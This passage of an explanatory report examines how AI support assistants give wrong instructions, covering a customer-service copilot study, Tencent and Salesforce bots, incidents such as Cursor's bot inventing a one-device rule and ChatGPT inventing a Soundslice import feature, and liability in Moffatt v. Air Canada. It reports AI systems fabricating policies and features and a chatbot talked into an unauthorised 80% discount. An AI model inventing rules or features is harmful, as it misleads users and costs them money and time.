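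*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *β*·AIᵢₜ + *γ*·*X*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the result for person *i* in month *t*, such as issues resolved per hour. The term *α*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between people, *δ*ₜ for what affects everyone in a given month, and *X*ᵢₜ for experience. AIᵢₜ is 1 if the person has the tool that month and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the tool's estimated effect, and *ε*ᵢₜ is unexplained variation. If someone's rate rises from 2.0 to 2.5 issues per hour after receiving the tool, while the rate of similar colleagues without it rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect is 0.3 issues per hour.

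This method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool, which might not be true because managers decided who received it first. When the researchers instead used the date the first member of a person's team got the tool, the effect was 0.55 issues per hour rather than 0.30. Other versions of the method gave estimates between 0.22 and 0.58. The tool clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

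### New staff gained the most

| Measure | All staff | Less than a month's experience | More than a year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | +0.30 (15%) | +0.71 | +0.03, not significant |
| Share of chats resolved | +1.3 points, not significant | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Customer satisfaction | No significant change | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Requests for a manager | −0.9 points | Probably fell more than average | Probably fell less than average |

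The paper shows some of the results by staff experience only as charts, and the results for manager requests are noisy. Staff with two months' experience and the tool did as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no tool.

Most of the average gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and staff handled more of them at once. Staff were already resolving 82% of chats, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in that share runs from −0.4 to about +3 percentage points, but the calculation based on team dates gave a significant increase of 7.4 points.

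Brynjolfsson and colleagues say requests for a manager fell by almost 25%, from a rate of about 6%. But a fall of 0.9 percentage points from 6% would be about 15%, so the 25% fits better with the average of 3.8% in their results table. Either way, fewer customers lost confidence in the person helping them. Better instructions may not be the reason, because the developers had also trained the tool to prefer empathetic replies, and customers' messages became noticeably friendlier.

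The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where chats became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. A link to the right help page is more useful for setting up child support deductions from wages, which few staff have done, than for resetting a password, which even new staff know how to do.

### Following and ignoring suggestions

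On average, staff followed 38% of the suggestions, meaning that they copied the text or typed something very similar. With the tool, the fifth of staff who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month resolved 0.21 more issues per hour, and the fifth who followed the most resolved 0.43 more. Following suggestions may have helped, or people may have followed them more when the tool suited their work. Staff, including those who were sceptical at first, followed more suggestions over time.

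The other 62% of suggestions were not necessarily wrong. Many may have been greetings that staff preferred to write themselves, or answers they already knew. The 38% also doesn't show how well staff filtered out errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong. Both of these cases are consistent with the published figure:

| | Staff catch some errors | Staff catch no errors |
|---|---|---|
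| Right suggestions followed | 360 of 900 | 342 of 900 |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 20 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| All suggestions followed | 38% | 38% |
| Share of followed suggestions that are wrong | 5% | 10% |

To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check whether each suggestion was correct, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no such check.

### Lower quality among the most skilled

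The most skilled fifth of staff resolved no more issues per hour with the tool, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction showed small but statistically significant declines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions may have distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. These workers increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else.

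Chance could explain part of this decline. The researchers defined skill partly by recent resolution rates and satisfaction scores, so some people reached the top fifth through a lucky few months, and their scores would have fallen anyway. They checked for this effect in issues resolved per hour but do not describe a similar check for quality. However, quality also fell slightly among the staff who had worked there longest, and a lucky few months would not have put anyone in that group.

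*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in a randomised experiment with staff who handle refunds and returns at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Top performers who used the tool received lower ratings, and more of their customers returned with the same problem within three days. Luck is unlikely to explain much of this decline, because the tool was assigned at random and top performers without it should slip back just as much. Those with the tool also spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, so divided attention may have done more harm than wrong suggestions.

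### When the tool was down

The tool sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, so the researchers could test whether staff had learned from it. During these outages, staff still finished chats faster than before they had the tool. The benefit was small after a month of use and larger after three. Staff who had followed suggestions closely showed a clear benefit, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement.

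Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The paper's appendix also shows that the close followers' chats had already shortened by roughly three minutes before these staff received the tool. Part of the later improvement may be a continuation of that trend.

The outage results cover only how long chats took, because the researchers did not know which individual chats ended in a solution. Staff who had memorised a wrong menu path from the tool could give it as quickly as a correct one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the company's product was relatively stable, and that in a fast-changing setting such a tool could spread outdated practices from old chats. If a release moved a button, staff could keep giving the old instruction even with the tool switched off.

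### What the results reveal about wrong instructions

On average, the tool did not reduce the share of chats that staff resolved, so any harm from wrong suggestions was probably no greater than the benefit from good ones. The harm could still be considerable. For example, if good suggestions helped staff resolve an extra 4% of chats and wrong ones stopped them from resolving 3%, the resolution rate would rise by one percentage point, which is close to the measured change.

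Some wrong instructions would not show up. A customer who sets up a payroll deduction incorrectly may leave the chat satisfied and discover the error only at the end of the tax year. Ratings are a poor guide to such errors. In the Alibaba experiment, the tool raised customers' average ratings but had no significant effect on how many came back with the same problem.

Unlike a user alone with an assistant, the staff also had product training and could hear from the customer within minutes that a button was missing. In the PowerPoint and Excel experiment, P15 had nobody to ask about the missing zigzag option. A similar tool built on a current model would probably make fewer errors than one built on GPT-3, but staff might check its suggestions less carefully as they came to trust it.

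Having staff check every reply is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours, so it would still need most of its staff. Companies can save far more by letting the assistant answer users directly, but some unreviewed support bots have given customers false information.

### Assistants that answer users directly

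Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has an assistant for users of its data-processing platform. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SiriusHelper* that the assistant reduced support tickets by 20.8%. For specialised problems, it first searches procedures that experts wrote or a program extracted from past tickets. If these don't help, it tries internal documentation, then the web, and finally the language model's memory, where fabricated instructions are most likely.

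When a user still needs help from a person, a program analyses the ticket to find out why the assistant failed, for example because a document was missing. This corrects only the failures that users report. The 20.8% is the developers' own figure, and tickets can also fall because people gave up or followed a wrong instruction without noticing.

Salesforce has an assistant on its help site that answers customers' questions about Salesforce products. The company's figures for how many conversations it resolves vary widely:

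- About nine months after the launch, executives gave a figure of 84%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*.
- In mid-2026, the figure was 70% of 4.3 million inquiries. Carter (2026), in *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*, points out that Salesforce gave no time period and that nobody had audited it.
- By November 2026, Salesforce reported more than 63% of over five million conversations.

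If the last two figures were both running totals and used the same definition, the assistant would have resolved only about 20% of the most recent 700,000 conversations. It seems more likely that the definition or the period changed.

The executives also said support cases had fallen by 5%. Salesforce receives about two million support requests a year, so this is roughly 100,000 fewer. At the 45,000 conversations a week that VentureBeat reports, an 84% resolution rate would mean about two million resolved conversations a year, or 20 for every support request avoided. Many of these customers would probably have found the answer on a help page, and requests might have risen without the assistant. Even so, "resolved" does not mean the assistant saved a member of staff from handling the question.

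Carter asks who decides that an issue is resolved, and considers it weak evidence of resolution if the customer simply didn't ask for a person. Salesforce now sells a similar assistant for $2 per resolution, with no charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback. A conversation could therefore count as resolved even if the assistant invented a menu path and the customer found out only after leaving.

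A second Alibaba experiment used repeat contacts, which are a better measure. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI system answered customers directly, and staff could take over. When nobody took over, customers contacted support again as often as after chats with staff, but gave lower ratings. These chats probably involved easier questions. When staff took over because the system couldn't handle a question, the chats matched those staff had handled from the start in ratings and repeat contacts, but took longer.

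Even tracking repeat contacts misses errors that customers never discover. Companies could find more of these errors by having experts check a sample of conversations marked as resolved, as Adobe does with its assistant's answers. Salesforce reports its resolution figures without an error rate.

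## Public incidents of invented features and wrong steps

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, found that moving to another computer logged them out. One user asked customer support why, and a support bot called "Sam" replied by email with an invented rule. It said that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*.

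In this case the software really was logging people out, so their own experience seemed to confirm the invented rule. An invented button is easier to detect, because users can look for it and see that it is missing.

The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others said they were cancelling, including one who ran ten machines at once and did not want to pay for ten subscriptions. About three hours later, a Cursor representative replied that customers could use several machines and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". The technology site eWeek reports that a security update had caused the logouts. The company fixed the problem, refunded affected users and began labelling support replies written by AI.

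The number of customers who cancelled Cursor is unknown. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a "wave" of cancellations, but the public evidence is mainly users' posts, and people who angrily announce that they are cancelling do not always cancel. The false answer that the logouts were deliberate may also have delayed the repair, since customers who believed it had no reason to report a bug. Companies buy Cursor for their programmers, but this case concerns an account rule, not the steps of a business task.

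### A feature that Soundslice did not have

Soundslice is a website for practising music. Its scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that the site can play. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, co-founder Holovaty (2025) describes finding uploaded screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the scanner's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters.

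The scanner could not read this notation, and the uploads puzzled Holovaty for weeks. He then tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played. Users could create an account, but ChatGPT had invented the import step.

The company considered adding disclaimers to the site but instead built the importer, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list of software to write that year. It also changed the wording in the scanner to tell people about the new feature. The importer made the fabricated instruction correct, but the work fell to a company that had not made the mistake. Holovaty does not say how long the work took or how many people had opened an account to use a feature that did not exist. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* also covers the case.

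Soundslice, which makes software for musicians, discovered the error because people who followed ChatGPT's advice tried to upload something, and each failed upload appeared in the logs. In business software, a clerk who looks for a menu item that does not exist usually leaves no trace, because there is no click to record. The maker of an accounting system could therefore have the same problem for years without finding out.

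### Copilot and the size of text in Windows

On 12 November 2025, Microsoft posted a short advertisement on X in which the YouTuber Judner Aura asked Copilot for help with making the text on a Windows screen bigger. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* and Windows Latest (2025) describe the exchange:

1. Aura asked where to click, and Copilot highlighted the Display settings.
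2. Aura asked what to click next, and Copilot highlighted the Scale option.
3. Aura asked which percentage to choose, and Copilot recommended 150%, which was already selected.

Aura chose 200% without commenting on the advice.

Critics objected that Copilot should have gone to the Text size setting under Accessibility. Copilot's choice, Scale, would also have worked, but it enlarges everything else along with the text, which is more than the user had asked for. Instructions on Microsoft's website list the Text size slider first, as the least disruptive method, and Scale second.

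The percentage was a clearer mistake, because 150% was already selected and choosing it again would have changed nothing. Copilot made this error even though the current value was visible on the screen. Windows Latest suggests that Copilot may have picked 150% because Windows recommends it.

When Windows Latest repeated the request, Copilot again began with Display but then led the user to the correct Accessibility setting. The advertisement also didn't show that the user has to turn on a feature called Copilot Vision and share the window before Copilot can highlight anything.

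Viewers noticed the errors within days, and X users added a correction beneath the post. Microsoft then deleted the post, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes in the demo* (2025). The only documented damage was to Microsoft's reputation, because Aura already knew what to do. A less experienced user might have concluded that the text could not get any bigger. This was a consumer advertisement about a basic setting, though office workers use Windows too.

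### Support bots for Zoom and ChatGPT

*Just the Facts, Please* (2026), by DevelopSense, a consultancy that teaches software testing, describes a small test of the virtual agent for Zoom, which many companies use for video meetings. The tester asked which version of Zoom was current. In one trial, the agent gave a version number from an older family of releases. In another, it said that Zoom's support pages did not list the current version, although they did. A third answer linked to the system requirements instead of the release history.

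The assistant's first answer was outdated, and the second time it wrongly declined to answer. DevelopSense records no loss from either. A company's staff could still put off an update if they believed a wrong version number.

These trials also show why testing a support bot once is not enough. DevelopSense recommends asking the same question several times and in many wordings, and had ChatGPT write 30 versions of the question about Zoom. If a bot answers a question wrongly 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, 30 attempts have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of producing at least one wrong answer, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

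Tiernan Ray reported in ZDNET in 2025 that OpenAI's support bot had described a function that the ChatGPT app lacked. Such errors can also be hard to report. In the forum post *How do you contact support to report a bug?*, a customer with a business subscription describes circular routes to support and no formal process for reporting bugs. According to OpenAI's help page, a virtual assistant handles each new support chat first, and a person may join if it can't resolve the issue.

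EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT had also referred some people with technical problems to 404 Media, a news outlet, for help. 404 Media's staff had received dozens of messages that seemed AI-generated, but they did not estimate how often ChatGPT makes such referrals.

### Why counts of incidents give no error rate

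*The State of Enterprise AI Failures: 2026*, a report by the company ChatSee, covers more than 10,000 failures of AI systems in companies between 2023 and 2026. Ellison, writing for the news site Forkast, says hallucination accounts for less than 10% of them and concludes that companies worry too much about invented facts and too little about agents that take actions.

The figure is a share of recorded failures, so it can fall even if assistants invent as much as before. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 failures, of which 400 are hallucinations. Companies then start using agents, and the collection gains 5,000 failures of other kinds and 100 more hallucinations. The share of hallucinations falls from 40% to about 8%, although their number has risen.

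The share also depends on what counts as a hallucination. An assistant that accurately repeats an outdated help page, or sends a clerk to a real but wrong field, has not invented anything, so both errors could belong to the other 90%.

The way people collect cases also affects how many false statements they find. Testers who read answers closely will find more than people who collect cases based on visible breakdowns. Testlio, a software testing company, counts the bugs its testers find. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Testlio considers accuracy and hallucination a more immediate threat to companies than bias, which made up about 2.3% of its bugs.

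To calculate an error rate, someone would have to know how many answers the assistants gave, including the correct ones. The number of reported incidents depends on several factors:

reported incidents = answers × share that are wrong × share of errors that users notice × share of those that they report

Suppose two assistants each give a million answers. The first is wrong 1% of the time, and users notice half of its errors and report 2% of those they notice. The second is wrong 10% of the time, but its errors are harder to spot, so users notice only 5% of them and again report 2% of those they notice. Users file 100 reports about each assistant, although the second makes ten times as many errors.

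Public databases have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the invented login rule as one incident with three reports, regardless of how many customers received the false answer. It notes that the incident reportedly led to cancellations but gives no number. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify its cases. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents, too few to show how reliably a model would sort rare kinds of error.

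News coverage is even more selective. Fisher's article lists other well-known chatbot failures, including a delivery company's bot that swore at a customer and a Virgin Money bot that objected to the word "virgin". Failures like these are more newsworthy than a purchasing assistant that names the wrong menu.

### Who bears the loss

The clearest ruling on a chatbot's false instructions involved Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund. Air Canada refused because its rules excluded applications made after travel.

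In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

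The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements. The last column shows how they would apply to a clerk who follows an assistant's wrong steps and whose company pays a supplier late as a result.

| Requirement | Finding in Moffatt's case | Likely difficulty for the clerk's company |
|---|---|---|
| The seller owed a duty of care | Yes, because it was serving a consumer | A contract between two companies may limit the duty |
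| The statement was untrue or misleading | Yes, another page on the site contradicted it | Someone has to have kept the answer |
| The seller was negligent | Yes, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | The software maker may be able to show careful testing |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Yes | The assistant may have displayed a warning |
| The reliance caused a loss | Yes, Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare | The clerk may also have made a mistake |

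The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. So even when an assistant cites its sources, a link to a correct page may not excuse a wrong answer.

Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff but did not provide the relevant part, so Rivers found that it had not proved this defence. The ruling therefore does not settle how a contract could affect liability. A software maker that could show a signed contract excluding liability for generated answers would be in a stronger position, and the customer might have to bear the loss.

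Warnings are already common. Windows Latest shows one in the Copilot app saying that Copilot may make mistakes. Microsoft and Adobe also tell business users to check their assistants' answers, as described earlier. Such advice is weaker than a contract term. It could make a customer's reliance on the answers seem less reasonable, but a clerk who has to ask for the steps probably doesn't know how to check them.

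The decision is a limited precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts. The chatbot may also not have been a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used artificial intelligence. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, so this uncertainty hardly affects its reasoning.

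A chatbot can also make promises that its owner never authorised. The law journal article *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who talked a small business's chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot generated a coupon code, which the ordering system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid. The article discusses whether customers can hold a business to such a promise because it came through an official channel.

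The reasoning in Moffatt's case would not have helped Soundslice, which was not responsible for ChatGPT's false statement but did the extra work anyway. The same could happen when a clerk asks a general chatbot about an accounting program. The program's maker did not write the answer, and the chatbot's maker has no contract with the supplier who gets paid late.

### Documented and plausible losses

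Moffatt's case has the most precise record of a loss, though it did not involve software instructions. Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and Rivers used C$1,630.36.

For software, the documented harm is smaller or unquantified. Cursor paid refunds and lost an unknown number of customers, and Soundslice built a feature it had not planned. In the experiments described earlier, people failed to finish tasks after following wrong steps, but the tasks were not real work. No public case appears to record a sum of money lost because an assistant in accounting, purchasing or customer-management software gave wrong instructions.

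Such losses are still plausible. A wrong payment term can lead to a late fee, and a deleted record may take hours to restore. The most common loss is probably time. If an assistant answers 100,000 how-to questions a month, 5% of the answers are wrong, and each wrong answer wastes ten minutes, users lose more than 800 working hours a month in total. No single user loses enough to complain about.

A small loss is not worth the time and money it takes to pursue. Moffatt first applied for the refund in November 2022, wrote to the airline repeatedly over the following months, and received a decision in February 2024. The tribunal refunds its fee only to those who win. With a fee of C$125 and an even chance of winning, a claim for less than C$125 would lose money on average, even without counting the claimant's time.

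Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Clerks rarely have a reason to save the instructions they follow in a side panel, and the conversation may be gone by the time a supplier complains. The accounting system will still show the change under the clerk's name, so the company will probably treat it as the clerk's mistake, and many clerks would too.

Even when a company traces a loss to the assistant, it is likely to contact the software maker privately. The maker can correct the answer or offer a credit, and neither company has much reason to publish the case. The incidents that became public involved unusual circumstances, such as an audience of programmers on Reddit or an advertisement that anyone could watch.
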